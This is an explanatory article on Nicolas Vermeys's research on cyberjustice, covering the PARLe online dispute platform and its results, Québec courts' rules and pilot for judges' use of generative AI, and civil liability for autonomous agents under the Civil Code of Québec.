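# Nicolas Vermeys on artificial intelligence in the courts, civil liability and information security

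## Vermeys, the Cyberjustice Laboratory and the PARLe platform

Nicolas Vermeys is a Canadian law professor who studies how digital technology changes the work of courts, civil liability law and the duty to keep information secure. He teaches at the Université de Montréal, where he earned his master's degree and doctorate. He is a member of the Québec Bar and holds the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) qualification from (ISC)². His ODR.info biography, *Nicolas Vermeys*, highlights two of his books: *Responsabilité civile et sécurité informationnelle* (2010), on civil liability and information security, and *Droit codifié et nouvelles technologies : le Code civil* (2015), on new technologies and the Civil Code of Québec.

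The Civil Code of Québec contains the province's general private law, including contracts, property and the duty to repair harm. The other provinces rely mainly on judge-made common law in these areas. Under the Constitution Act, 1867, Québec legislates on property and civil rights and administers justice in the province, while the federal Parliament legislates on criminal law, banking and interprovincial trade.

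Vermeys's posts have changed, and the published accounts conflict. The university biography *Nicolas Vermeys* lists him in November 2019 as associate dean for the administration of programmes and associate director of the Cyberjustice Laboratory. That autumn he also taught a first course devoted to AI and law. By late 2024 ODR.info listed him as director of the Centre de recherche en droit public, the university's public-law research centre, and still as associate director of the laboratory. An undated Cyberjustice Laboratory staff list names him as co-director, but it is probably out of date, because it also names Vincent Gautrais as head of the research centre. A laboratory news item of 2 March 2026 gives the laboratory's director as Karim Benyekhlef, another Montréal law professor. Four weeks later the laboratory described Vermeys as its *directeur adjoint*, which matches the older title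 of associate director.

### What the laboratory does

Cyberjustice means the use of digital technology in courts and in settling disputes, and the study of its effects. The Cyberjustice Laboratory writes software, including an electronic court registry, a courtroom interface and a virtual tribunal, and its researchers study how such tools affect their users. In *Découvrez nos chantiers de l'été 2026 !* (2026), the laboratory listed seven active projects, some technical and some closer to sociology of law.

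One of the seven is JusticeBot, which gives legal information to people without a lawyer by asking them a structured series of questions. Hannes Westermann developed it during his doctorate at the Cyberjustice Laboratory, as the laboratory noted in *Appointment of Prof. Hannes Westermann and Dr. Thibault Biscahie as Fellows* (2025).

Vermeys also codirected a larger research programme, Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies (ACT), which looks at how AI and other tools can help the people who use and run the justice system. He heads two of its subprojects, one a pilot with Ontario's Condominium Authority Tribunal and the other on security issues stemming from AI tools. The pilot grew out of online dispute resolution (ODR), in which the parties negotiate, mediate or obtain a decision through an online platform. ODR is the field where the laboratory has had its most visible practical effect.

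### One complaint, from telephone call to mediation

The laboratory's own ODR platform is PARLe, short for *Plateforme d'aide au règlement des litiges en ligne*. The Office de la protection du consommateur, Québec's consumer protection office, adapted the software and opened it to the public on 7 November 2016, according to slides hosted by GREDICC, a consumer-law research group at the Université du Québec à Montréal. The Office now calls its version Parle consommation, and it is free for consumers.

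If a refrigerator fails after a year and the shop refuses to repair it, the buyer first contacts the Office de la protection du consommateur, usually by telephone. Calls made up 83% of the requests the Office handled between April 2025 and January 2026, it reported in *Étude des crédits 2026-2027* (2026), its written answers to opposition members on its budget. An inspector goes through the facts and explains the buyer's rights and possible remedies. The inspector may send an information kit for dealing with the shop directly or, if the shop takes part in PARLe, refer the buyer there instead. Consumers can only reach the platform through such a referral, so those whose merchant has not signed up cannot use it.

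On the platform, the buyer submits a file and can consult a plain-language sheet with the relevant articles of law. The buyer and the shop then negotiate in a private online space, and most files end at this stage. The negotiation has no standard length, but the platform can cut off a consumer who lets the allotted time run out.

If talks stall, either side can ask for a human mediator, an accredited lawyer or notary from outside the Office who normally receives $225 a file. According to the 2025-2026 budget figures, seventeen mediators billed the Office about $48,000. A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one. If mediation fails, the Office helps the consumer with the remaining remedies, such as a claim in small claims court.

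The software handles the file, the messages, the legal sheet and the deadlines. People assess the complaint, make the offers and mediate, and a three-person Office team keeps the service running.

### Results in Québec

Nearly all the figures on PARLe come from the Office that runs it or the laboratory that designed it. In 2017-2018, the platform's first full financial year, the Office reported 784 settled files, an average of 29 business days to settle and 88% consumer satisfaction. Three years after the launch, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *PARLe* (2019) reported a 68% settlement rate, an average of 26 business days, the same 88% satisfaction and about 150 active merchants. The laboratory's *PARLe* (2020), an update written during the first pandemic closures, reported that the Office had referred more than 7,800 consumers by April 2020 and that the settlement rate was 70%. The platform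 stayed open during the closures.

The highest settlement rate on record was in 2022-2023, when 1,423 of the 1,784 files the Office closed (79.8%) ended in a settlement. The rate fell to 73.3% in the first half of the next year. In November 2024 the Office told Radio-Canada's consumer programme that the rate averaged 76%, but was only 56% for cars, as the Cyberjustice Laboratory reported in *La facture* (2024). More than 250 merchants were using the platform by then.

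The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Sondage de satisfaction auprès des usagers des services de l'Office* (2025) includes a survey of PARLe users whose files closed between April 2024 and March 2025. The research firm Segma Recherche received 383 replies to 2,349 invitations and weighted them to match how the files had closed. The Office puts the settlement rate at 71%, after an average of 28 days. Negotiation produced agreements in 55% of files and mediation in 6%, while in another 11% the consumer simply reported that the matter had been settled. The agreements that can be traced to the platform's two stages therefore come to about 61%, which is ten points below the Office's figure but still a good result for a free service.

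Users rated the negotiation process 7.7 out of 10, which looks worse than the 88% of earlier years or the 89% that the Office cited in *Régler un litige avec un commerçant d'autos facilement, rapidement et gratuitement*, its announcement of a partnership with car dealers. The scales differ, so the gap does not prove a decline. Mediators received the lowest ratings. The 66 respondents who rated them gave an average of 6.5 for constructive help, and on the survey's scale any score under 7 calls for immediate action.

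Mediation is also slower. Of the 2,046 files the Office handled between April 2025 and January 2026, 246 went to a mediator and 139 of those (57%) settled. The mediated settlements took 67 days on average, including the negotiation beforehand. Mediation settled 62% of the retail disputes and 42% of the vehicle disputes referred to it. The lower rate for vehicles matters because used cars are the largest category of complaint to the Office, with 4,658 in the same ten months.

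### A tribunal behind the platform

Ontario's Condominium Authority Tribunal hears disputes between condominium owners and the corporations that run their buildings, on matters such as access to records, noise, pets and parking. It opened in 2017 and works entirely online. The laboratory counts both the tribunal and the Québec consumer office among the case studies for its software. Both start with negotiation, followed by mediation. The tribunal adds a third stage, in which one of its members decides the case.

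The Condominium Authority of Ontario's *CAO Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) shows that its tribunal accepted a record 371 cases out of 614 applications in the year to March 2026. It closed 327: 74 in negotiation, 112 in mediation, 121 in adjudication and 20 while still pending a first stage. More than a third of closed cases thus needed adjudication, which PARLe lacks in Québec. The tribunal began hearings an average of 10.6 days after a case reached adjudication, and it released 92% of its decisions and orders within 30 days of the end of the case.

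These closures can't be compared with Québec's 71% settlement rate, because a case can also close when the applicant gives up or the tribunal dismisses it. The tribunal issued 82 dismissal orders that year, up from 33, mostly over matters outside its powers, such as repairs and chargebacks. User satisfaction can't be compared either, because the authority's published score of 65% covers its self-help web pages, not the tribunal.

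*Rangan v. Metropolitan Toronto Condominium Corporation No. 996* (2026), a decision of the Condominium Authority Tribunal, shows how the third stage works in practice. A unit owner without a lawyer faced a corporation that had one. The parties argued in writing, online, from 28 January to 5 March 2026, and the vice-chair gave reasons on 21 April. Such orders are enforceable; in another case that month, the Condominium Authority Tribunal (2026) noted that a party could enforce the order's terms through the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. A merchant in Québec can stop answering if a negotiation goes badly, but a corporation in Ontario that does so still faces a decision.

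### Online dispute resolution as a public service

In *Online Dispute Resolution Platforms as a Public Service*, Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas (2019) presented PARLe as a platform that is transforming the Canadian justice system. In *ODR as a Public Service*, Vermeys and Roberge (2019) used three examples: PARLe at the consumer office, the Ontario tribunal and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. They argued that such public platforms can increase litigants' sense of justice while respecting basic legal tenets.

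Online dispute resolution (ODR) began as an alternative to the justice system. Canadian courts, tribunals and public bodies have since built it into the legal process, as the Cyberjustice Laboratory observed in *An Open Discussion on Online Dispute Resolution (ODR) as a Public Service* (2019), the announcement of a seminar on the subject. The laboratory cautioned that such systems need careful planning beforehand and constant monitoring afterwards. If the aim is access to justice, a public operator has clear advantages. It can serve small claims that no private provider would find profitable, it has no stake in keeping the merchant as a customer, and it can help the consumer when talks fail.

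Cost also supports the case. PARLe cost the Office $314,166 to operate in 2025-2026, or roughly $150 per file if that figure covers the same ten months as the file count. The average agreement in the 2025 survey was worth $1,005. The state does not own every part of this public platform. In February 2026 the Office awarded a Montréal company, BVC-Groupe Cyberjustice inc., a $259,640 contract for the software's licence and support, without a call for tenders. The same company had won a $395,089 contract in 2023 to move the platform from its first version to its second.

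The sense of justice is harder to establish. In the Office's survey, consumers who reached an agreement rated the negotiation process 8.8 out of 10, while those who did not rated it 4.7. People evidently judge the procedure largely by what they got from it. Yet consumers who got nothing still gave the Office 8.4 for fair treatment and 8.9 for respect. These ratings offer some support for Vermeys and Roberge, though they concern the Office as a whole more than the platform.

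Any online service risks excluding people who cannot use it. The Office reduces this risk by letting consumers explain their dispute to an inspector by telephone, and the ordinary courts remain open, but the negotiation takes place on a screen and largely in writing. The survey cannot show how many people are excluded, because Segma Recherche sent its invitations by email and only to people who already had a file. Nobody has published a count of consumers who turned down a referral because they lacked a computer or confidence in their writing. The constant monitoring that the laboratory called for would have to include these consumers.

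Unequal bargaining power is the more serious objection to PARLe in its Québec form. A retailer may handle dozens of files and knows what it usually pays, while the buyer has only one dispute. The legal information sheet narrows that gap, and users found it useful (8.1 out of 10), but it gives the buyer no leverage. In the 2024-2025 files, merchants abandoned the process in 14% of cases and refused to take part in another 4%. Among 50 surveyed consumers whose merchant had abandoned or refused the process, 38% took the matter no further. Those who did settle were mostly satisfied (8.6 out of 10), but satisfaction is weak evidence that the weaker party got what the law would have given, and no published study compares PARLe agreements with court awards in similar cases. Ontario's third stage addresses much of this objection, but it requires a formal hearing in which, as *Rangan* illustrates,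 one side may have counsel and the other not.

Selection also weakens the settlement rate as evidence. Merchants choose whether to join, and those willing to negotiate are the most likely to do so. PARLe had 2,046 files, while the Office received 26,263 complaints over the same period. The Office also steers disputes by type. In 2024-2025, problems with appliances and furniture mostly went to PARLe, while those with cars and home renovation mostly went to the information kits. Consumers who had only a kit reported a full or partial solution in 66% of cases, excluding those still in discussion, compared with 71% for PARLe. The Office rightly warns against reading such gaps as a measure of which service works better. Because the two services receive different kinds of dispute, the five-point difference does not prove that PARLe settles cases that would otherwise have failed.

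The car trade offers something closer to a test of PARLe, because almost all new-car dealers were to use it from January 2025 under a commitment by their trade association, which partly removes the merchants' self-selection. Since then, 42% of vehicle mediations have ended in settlement, which suggests that the platform's results will be less impressive as reluctant merchants and costlier disputes come in. However, that figure covers only 73 mediations and excludes disputes settled by negotiation. The result also fits a principle that frames a Podbean conversation between Vermeys and the host Ian Macduff, that the type of dispute should determine the type of tool. On the present evidence, PARLe suits modest retail claims against merchants who want to protect their reputation. The case for a public service is stronger where, as in Ontario, somebody can decide the dispute if the parties fail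 to agree.

### How much of this is AI

The Office describes no AI at any step of PARLe, where inspectors screen complaints and human mediators handle the hard ones. In 2025-2026, Ontario's Condominium Authority began publishing AI-generated, plain-language summaries of its tribunal's decisions, but a human member decides each case first. The authority also plans a new version of its online system for the following financial year.

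The laboratory's work on AI mediation is a separate research effort. In its project sheets for summer 2026, the Cyberjustice Laboratory described *LLMediator*, an online platform on which a large language model assists mediators and parties. Earlier experiments covered rewording messages and drafting agreements. The new module is meant to arrange both sides' facts in a timeline, flag contradictions and request missing evidence. In a second project, MediationAgent, the program would act as a shuttle mediator, dealing with each party in turn and preparing proposals in between. The goal for the summer was a prototype that could mediate between two simulated parties, with a pilot at an ODR provider or a bar association left for later. The laboratory also announced funding for a related study, led by Benyekhlef, of whether a language model can mediate complex cases.

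## AI in the work of judges and lawyers

In *The Computer as the Court*, a 2021 book chapter, Vermeys held that the AI of the time was not developed enough to replace judges, though it could support them as they reach decisions. His view depended on the state of the technology, which has improved greatly since. Québec's courts also distinguish between supporting judges and replacing them, but they do so on principle, because they consider judging a human act however capable the machine is.

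The Cyberjustice Laboratory gives only the title of a 2020 talk by Vermeys on AI's effects on judges. No public statement by him has been found on generative AI in legal practice or on the Québec rulings and court rules of 2025 and 2026.

### Prediction and explanation

Vermeys gave some of his reasons in *A Legal Perspective on the Trials and Tribulations of AI* (Giuffrida, Lederer and Vermeys, 2018), an article he wrote with two colleagues from William & Mary Law School in Virginia. The article discusses mainly liability, but it includes an example from the courts, in which a judge preparing to sentence an offender might consult an AI report that estimates the probability of reoffending.

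The three authors gave three possible reasons why the tool might wrongly rate members of a racial minority as more likely to reoffend: a defect in the algorithm, defects in the data, or data that accurately reflect a racially biased justice system. Better record-keeping would not fix the last problem, because the records may already show correctly whom the police arrested and the courts convicted. A judge who sees only the score can't tell which cause is responsible.

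Checking the tool is also difficult. Experts can, at least in theory, inspect its code, but there may be too much data to examine. Companies often keep their algorithms as trade secrets. A legislature could order companies to disclose them, but that would not help when even the programmers cannot explain how a deep-learning system reached its result. Giuffrida and colleagues added that a list of the cases a "robot lawyer" had consulted would not be a full explanation, because one would also have to understand the other systems and data sources it relied on.

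They also distinguished intelligence from reason, which the law requires before anyone can make a contract or be held liable. They were writing about legal personhood, but the distinction also fits the limit Vermeys places on AI in court. A program may accurately forecast how judges will rule, yet it can't be held responsible for a ruling. A lawyer advising a client on whether to settle may need only the forecast, but a judge has to decide what the law requires in the case at hand, and past rulings may have been wrong.

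The article left open whether a computer's output can be hearsay, an out-of-court statement that common-law courts generally exclude as proof of what it asserts. It also left open what lawyers must know about these technologies to avoid a malpractice suit.

### Faked documents as evidence

Vermeys dealt with evidence more fully in *Faux documents, mystification et Hypertrucage* (2019), a presentation for the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice. He distinguished documents with false content from those with a false source, such as an email sent fraudulently from another person's address. He then discussed computer-generated faces and deepfakes, which are highly realistic fake videos made with deep learning.

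In Canada, the burden of proof for electronic documents depends on whether federal or Québec law applies. Under the Canada Evidence Act, which covers criminal trials and other federal matters, whoever offers an electronic document must produce evidence capable of showing that it is what it appears to be. That party has a lighter burden under Québec's statute on information technology, where nobody has to prove that the technology used preserves a document's integrity unless the opponent first shows, on the balance of probabilities, that the document has been compromised. In *Benisty c. Kloda* (2018), which Vermeys quoted, the Québec Court of Appeal read this presumption as covering only the reliability of the technology, not the integrity of the document itself.

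Neither kind of integrity shows whether a video is genuine. A deepfake can remain unaltered after someone creates it, so the court still needs evidence of where the video came from and whether the events it shows took place.

The opposite danger is that a party will dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Vermeys's slides include *Pruneau c. Beaulieu* (2010), in which the defendant suggested that his emails were forgeries because emails are easy to fake. The judge rejected this for lack of proof, noting that the content and sequence of the messages looked real. The demand for proof still makes sense, but a plausible exchange of emails is weaker evidence now that a program can write one in seconds. The laboratory's blog post *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* (2025) observed that courts have long dealt with fabricated evidence, but AI has made convincing fakes easier to create.

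### Invented law in two Québec cases

Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, can produce hallucinated citations, which are references to judgments or texts that do not exist. National Magazine reported that the legal technology company CourtReady had logged 247 fictitious citations in Canada by 7 April 2026, and that the Federal Court appeared to be the most affected.

In *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade*, the Superior Court of Québec, the province's general trial court, had to decide whether to homologate (make enforceable) an arbitral award made in Paris in 2021. Laprade had no lawyer and, according to the law firm Lavery, told the court that he had drawn on all the strength AI could give him. A court can refuse homologation only on the few grounds in article 646 of the Code of Civil Procedure. On 1 October 2025, the judge found none of Laprade's arguments convincing.

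The judge also ordered Laprade to pay $5,000 under article 342 of the same code for citing authorities that did not exist. That article lets a court punish a substantial breach in the conduct of a case. Gowling WLG's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade* (2025) describes this as Québec's first judicial sanction related to AI. Laprade would have been free to use AI if he had checked the results. Lavery likewise says that Québec courts accept AI if the user verifies its output, can trace it and supports it with official sources.

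In the ARIHQ case, the arbitrator himself cited authorities that did not exist. Michel Jeanniot was arbitrating a dispute between an association of residential care providers (the Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec) and a public health body, and he made his award in August 2025. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court set it aside on 22 April 2026. He held that an arbitrator cannot delegate decision-making power to a third party, let alone to a large language model, according to *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Tribune. The University of Ottawa reports that the court inferred from the false references that AI might have been used.

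A court reviewing an arbitral award may not retry the dispute, and an ordinary mistake of law would not normally have been enough to set the award aside. Delegation is a more basic defect because the parties had a right to the judgment of the arbitrator appointed to hear them, and a fine would not have given them that.

Justice Sheehan drew on the work of Karen Eltis, a law professor at Ottawa. Eltis (2024), in *Déléguer l'autorité au système ?*, wrote about judges who lose some of their agency by handing part of their function to a system. Her concern applies even when the output is accurate. Vermeys objected in 2021 that AI was not yet good enough, an objection that would weaken as the tools improved. Eltis's concern could grow stronger, because people are more inclined to defer to a system that is usually right.

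In March 2026, *La Presse* reported that a Québec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The Superior Court confirmed in April that one of its judgments had raised such concerns and was before the Court of Appeal, but declined to comment on the merits.

### The Superior Court's pilot

Several Superior Court judges were already using ChatGPT and similar products on their own, which put confidential information at risk. The court decided to test a controlled alternative. Its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* limited the project to helping judges with specific tasks and ruled out automating legal reasoning.

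The pilot ran from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report* (2026). Forty-two judges volunteered, and the court chose 22, about 11% of its bench. It sorted the volunteers by field of law, district and ease with technology, then drew names at random within each category. One group had access throughout, another lost access before the end and a third started late. The court had also planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work.

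The judges used Microsoft Teams to access nine specialised chatbots, which the court called agents. One revised text and another translated between French and English. Four found provisions in particular statutes and reproduced them word for word. The other three corrected citations, retrieved passages from an internal family-law manual and solved computer problems.

The court configured the tools to refuse requests to draft judgments, interpret the law, summarise long texts, write legal opinions or help with a decision. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) had earlier reported that the tools would help with draft judgments, but the final limits ruled this out. Judges also had to keep personal and confidential information about current cases out of the system, because the court could not guarantee that all processing would take place in Canada.

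Writing and translation accounted for 71% of the 893 recorded sessions. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% agreed that the tools had made certain tasks more efficient, but only 47% agreed that they had sped up the exploration of research avenues. Among the judges surveyed after two months, 71% found the CAIJ Companion, a rival product from a Québec legal information centre, more reliable for legal research.

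Staff also tested each chatbot with ten questions or texts. The translator averaged 9.8 out of 10 and the Civil Code tool 9.0. The Criminal Code tool averaged 7.8, with individual scores as low as 3. The citation tool did well on nine questions and invented an author's first name on the tenth.

The Superior Court of Québec counted fewer than ten hallucinations in the whole project and called the problem marginal. The low count is encouraging, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed, and the usage data do not record the quality of individual exchanges. Most sessions also involved rewriting or translation, where a chatbot has few opportunities to invent a precedent. The statutory tools worked from texts the court had loaded, with web browsing switched off. A judge who asks a consumer chatbot for case law runs a much larger risk of receiving invented precedents.

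The court wrote that use of every tool had grown, although its own table shows that use fell by 15% for the Criminal Code tool and 45% for the bankruptcy tool. It also concluded from the three groups that uninterrupted access matters more than an early start, because 83% of the late starters had a positive experience, against 17% of those who lost access. Each of those two groups had only six respondents, so one judge's answer changes a group's result by 17 points. The low rating from those who lost access may also reflect annoyance at losing the tools.

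No respondent reported that AI had influenced a decision. Self-reports are weak evidence of this, because a judge may not notice how a suggested wording or summary has shaped their thinking. The pilot shows that judges value help with language and can get it without asking a machine to decide anything.

The court recommended offering the tools to all interested judges, with looser settings for writing. It also asked for its own technical staff. When Microsoft updated the underlying model before the launch, the court had to retest all the chatbots and delay the start by several weeks.

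### The common guidelines of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts announced common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. The four chief judges declared in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) that generative AI cannot do any part of the work of judging. The guidelines, the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, are recommendations, though some wording is categorical. They differ from the pilot's rules on several tasks.

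| Task | Superior Court pilot | September 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Revising and translating text | Allowed; the main use | Allowed for a judge's own text, but not draft judgments |
| Finding legal provisions | Allowed within loaded texts | Allowed within specified, closed sources, with every result checked |
| Summarising | Long texts refused | Allowed if purely descriptive and fully checked |
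| Predicting or determining the outcome | Refused | Not to be used to determine the outcome |
| Drafting a judgment | Refused | Not for the analysis, reasons or orders |
| Deciding | Refused | Reserved entirely to the judge |

The line between description and judgment is the hardest to apply. AI may set out what a witness said, and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. Every summary leaves something out, however, and choosing what to omit partly involves deciding what matters. The guidelines therefore require the judge to check the summary against notes, a recording, a transcript or the original document. According to the guidelines, this checking can cancel out the time saved.

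The confidentiality rules further limit the permitted uses. Judges should not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a current case, identifiable data or anything protected by law or court order. They should also not upload recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for that purpose. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. Judges may therefore use AI to summarise testimony in principle, but they can seldom upload it safely. Documents from the parties also pose a security risk because they may contain hidden instructions to the AI.

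These restrictions make sense for consumer products. According to the guidelines, no approved institutional tool was available, only months after the Superior Court had recommended wider use of its own tool. Until the courts have an approved tool, judges may not use AI to help write their most important documents, although help with writing was the most popular function in the pilot.

Under the guidelines, the judge remains responsible throughout, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used" (CFJC Today's translation). Judges do not have to tell the parties about their use of AI; the checklist only has them consider whether disclosing it would damage public confidence. Québec's labour tribunal has a stricter rule for litigants. Since 6 November 2025, the Tribunal administratif du travail (2025) has required them to state at the top of a document if AI generated any part of it. It is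 hard to see why parties should be told less about a judge's use of AI than they must disclose about their own, particularly if the aim is public trust.

The guidelines are also addressed only to judges, although law clerks often do research and prepare drafts. This gap is common in Canada. In Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, eleven courts reported following the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 principles, but only three had rules for clerks.

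### Delay, cost and people without lawyers

The best argument for going further is that the present system already fails many people. The Crown Court in England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a former British justice secretary, argued that AI could reduce such backlogs and deliver more uniform results faster and at lower cost. He acknowledged the risks to the integrity of the legal system. But delay is itself an injustice, and a person with a small claim may prefer a quick automated ruling, with a right to a human hearing afterwards, to a judge's decision years later.

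People without lawyers have the most to gain from AI, because a chatbot can explain a procedure or organise an argument for someone who cannot pay for advice. They are also the least able to detect an invented precedent, as Laprade's $5,000 penalty illustrates. The Barreau du Québec's *Guide pratique pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, written for people who represent themselves, sensibly explains the risks and also gives advice for before, during and after a session with the AI. Reliable free tools would help these litigants more than warnings alone.

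The case for automated judgments is weaker. A judge gives reasons so that the losing party can understand the result and challenge it. A language model can produce fluent reasons, but nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached the result. Giuffrida and colleagues identified this opacity in 2018. Human judges also sometimes justify a conclusion they first reached by instinct, but they have sworn to decide impartially, must stand behind their reasons and can face discipline for misconduct. Paar (2026) similarly argued in *Justice Not Found* that AI can sound like a judge but cannot effectively take on the role.

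Judicial independence also raises a practical problem, because somebody has to choose the model, its sources and its instructions. Québec's Ministry of Justice controls the Superior Court's budget and must approve its hiring, and the government and other public bodies regularly appear before the court as parties. During the pilot, the court took care to keep the ministry's technical choices from affecting the chatbots' content. Keeping them separate would be harder, and far more important, if the software recommended outcomes.

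Giacalone (2026), in *Not a Robot Judge*, observed that AI is already changing civil justice by changing how legal systems work around the people in them. AI could shorten delays by helping with translation, filing and legal information without influencing the decision, which fits the supporting role that Vermeys accepts. Québec does not yet have evidence that this help will shorten delays. The Superior Court did not measure how long cases took, and 65% of the judges who answered its question on workload said that theirs had stayed the same.

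## Who pays when an autonomous agent causes harm

A person who suffers harm in Québec normally has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the loss. Machines that choose their own actions make this difficult, because the user may have done nothing wrong and the programmer may not know why the machine acted as it did. Vermeys (2018), in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, asked how the Civil Code of Québec would handle such cases and whether it needs a new rule. He defined an autonomous agent as a machine or program that determines its own actions without a third party's intervention. He saw a new legal question in systems that keep learning, but not in robot vacuum cleaners.

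The proposals Vermeys surveyed, most of them American, ranged from leaving the law unchanged to writing special rules for AI. He reduced them to three options for Québec: treat the agent as a thing, make it a legal person, or create a separate liability regime for it. An agent is a thing by default, because it has no legal personality and someone can own it.

### The custodian of a thing

Under article 1465 of the Civil Code, the custodian of a thing must compensate the victim for harm caused by the thing's autonomous act, unless he proves he was not at fault. The victim does not have to prove negligence. Giuffrida and colleagues likened this rule to *res ipsa loquitur*, a common-law doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself.

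Jurists have traditionally understood "autonomous" to mean moving without direct human intervention. This describes a driverless car that hits a pedestrian, but a chatbot that defames somebody does not move. Vermeys replied that the law can also treat a thing as dynamic if it played an active part in causing the harm. Besides, judges and commentators added the requirement of movement, which is not in the text of article 1465. A statute can cover later inventions if its purpose justifies this and its wording is general enough, and he thought the article met both conditions. His reading is persuasive, since the article's wording does not distinguish harm done by words from harm done by a mechanical arm. Québec's courts do not appear to have applied the article to an AI system yet.

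The custodian is harder to identify. Custody means the power to supervise, direct and control a thing. Vermeys quoted the French jurist Jean Carbonnier, who thought a custodian must be able to master every element of the thing, perhaps even its internal secrets, to prevent harm. The user of an agent usually cannot see its code. The programmer knows the code but loses control of a deep-learning system as it gradually moves beyond its original programming.

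Even if a court treated the user as custodian, Vermeys expected the user to escape liability fairly easily, because a reasonably careful person can't be expected to master an artificial neural network. But the standard of care should not depend on mastering the network, because a careful user can choose a suitable tool, limit what it may do and check its results without understanding how it works. Laprade, for example, could have discovered that his citations were false without knowing anything about neural networks. His case concerned court procedure, not article 1465, but a judge could expect similar checks from a custodian.

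Practising lawyers also consider the point unsettled. Fasken's *Self-Driving Vehicles and Civil Liability* (2026), a law-firm bulletin, notes that a driver who used an automated system as instructed could deny having had control of the car. A court might still count against the driver the decision to switch the system on. The driver is more likely to be the custodian of a car that controls only its speed or steering than of one that needs no human.

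Lavery's *La responsabilité des biens intelligents* (2023) suggests that there may be two custodians, one controlling the thing during use and the other controlling the algorithm. Each could be liable if their own fault contributed to the harm. This division suits the agents of 2026 better than the single custodian Vermeys was looking for. Many agents run on a company's servers, where the company can restrict, update or withdraw the model at any time. The company cannot predict every output, but it has far more power to prevent harm than a programmer who has already handed over the software.

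### Four reasons a car might not stop

The victim can also sue the manufacturer, distributor or supplier. Article 1468 makes them liable to third parties for harm caused by a safety defect in a movable thing. Under article 1469, a thing has such a defect if, in all the circumstances, it does not offer the safety one is normally entitled to expect, for example because of poor design or manufacture, or inadequate warnings.

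Vermeys imagined a smart car that fails to stop at an intersection. Its brakes may be defective, or the programmer may have left out the instruction to stop. The scene may be unlike anything in the data the car learned from, or somebody may have stuck a film over the stop sign so that the sensors no longer recognise it.

He thought a court could fairly easily separate the manufacturer's responsibility from the programmer's, especially if a third party had added the software to a finished car. Dividing responsibility among the programmer, the person who trained the algorithm and the owner of the data would be much harder, and sometimes impossible, because of the same opacity that makes AI sentencing tools hard to check. Article 1480 can make several wrongdoers each liable for the whole loss, but it would not help much, since on his reading it requires a distinct fault by each.

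Giuffrida and colleagues gave a larger example, in which a dam fails while an AI system controls it. The system relies on thousands of sensors from several vendors and on data from independent companies, and it shares its decisions with AI devices owned by others. The victims could sue everyone involved, but the blame might be spread too widely for any court to allocate.

Dividing fault is a bigger problem for the defendants than for the victim, because the test under article 1468 is whether the car was safe enough, not whose mistake made it unsafe. A car that runs a stop sign because of bad brakes, bad code or insufficient data fails that test. The altered sign is more debatable, though a car that misreads a sign because of a piece of film may itself be badly designed. Lavery cites a 2016 decision in which the Québec Court of Appeal held the maker of an air exchanger liable even though the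 defect came from a subcontractor's motor. Lavery expects smart components to increase the number of claims that manufacturers then bring against their suppliers.

The victim still has to prove that the system failed and that the failure caused the damage. According to Fasken, this will generally require expert evidence and may require the vehicle's logs, software versions and sensor data. Since 2023, Québec's consumer law has required manufacturers to give vehicle owners and long-term lessees access to data, but only for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. A third party whose property the car damaged has no such right unless a regulation grants it.

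### Defects that nobody could have known about

Under article 1473, the maker has a defence if it proves that nobody could have known of the defect, given the state of knowledge when it made, distributed or supplied the thing. Vermeys considered this defence a particular problem for victims because deep learning was so new.

His own examples show that the defence had limits even in 2018. He cited a 2017 report that stickers on road signs could confuse self-driving cars, and a 2012 article on data poisoning, which is corrupting an AI system with false or hostile data. A maker could hardly have called either danger unknowable. By 2026 Québec's courts were warning judges that documents can contain hidden instructions to an AI, so the maker of an agent that follows such instructions would have trouble pleading ignorance.

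Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on what counts as "the defect". A maker may know that its agent sometimes invents facts but be unable to predict which ones. If the defect is this general tendency, the defence will rarely succeed for familiar kinds of failure, whereas treating the particular error as the defect could excuse almost anything a learning system does. The general reading is better, because a brake manufacturer does not escape liability by showing that it could not predict which car would crash.

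Vermeys also left out half of the condition. Under the full text, which Lacroix (2021) quoted in *Portrait-robot de la responsabilité du robot*, the maker must also show that it did not neglect its duty to inform once it learned of the defect. Lavery cites *Brousseau c. Laboratoires Abbott*, a 2019 Court of Appeal decision, for the rule that this duty continues as knowledge of the risks advances. A company that receives daily reports of its agent's failures therefore cannot rely indefinitely on what it knew at launch.

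Another defence in article 1473 may be more useful to makers of chatbots. They are not liable if the victim knew or could have known of the defect, or could have foreseen the harm. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes could support this defence against a user who relied on its answer. It would be much less effective against someone the chatbot defamed who never saw the warning.

### Cars and Québec's insurance rules

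Québec's insurance rules exclude most car accidents from these articles. Fasken explains that the public automobile insurer, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec, compensates people for bodily injury whatever caused the accident. Victims generally cannot sue the driver, owner or manufacturer. The pedestrian in Vermeys's example would therefore claim from the public insurer, even if the software caused the accident.

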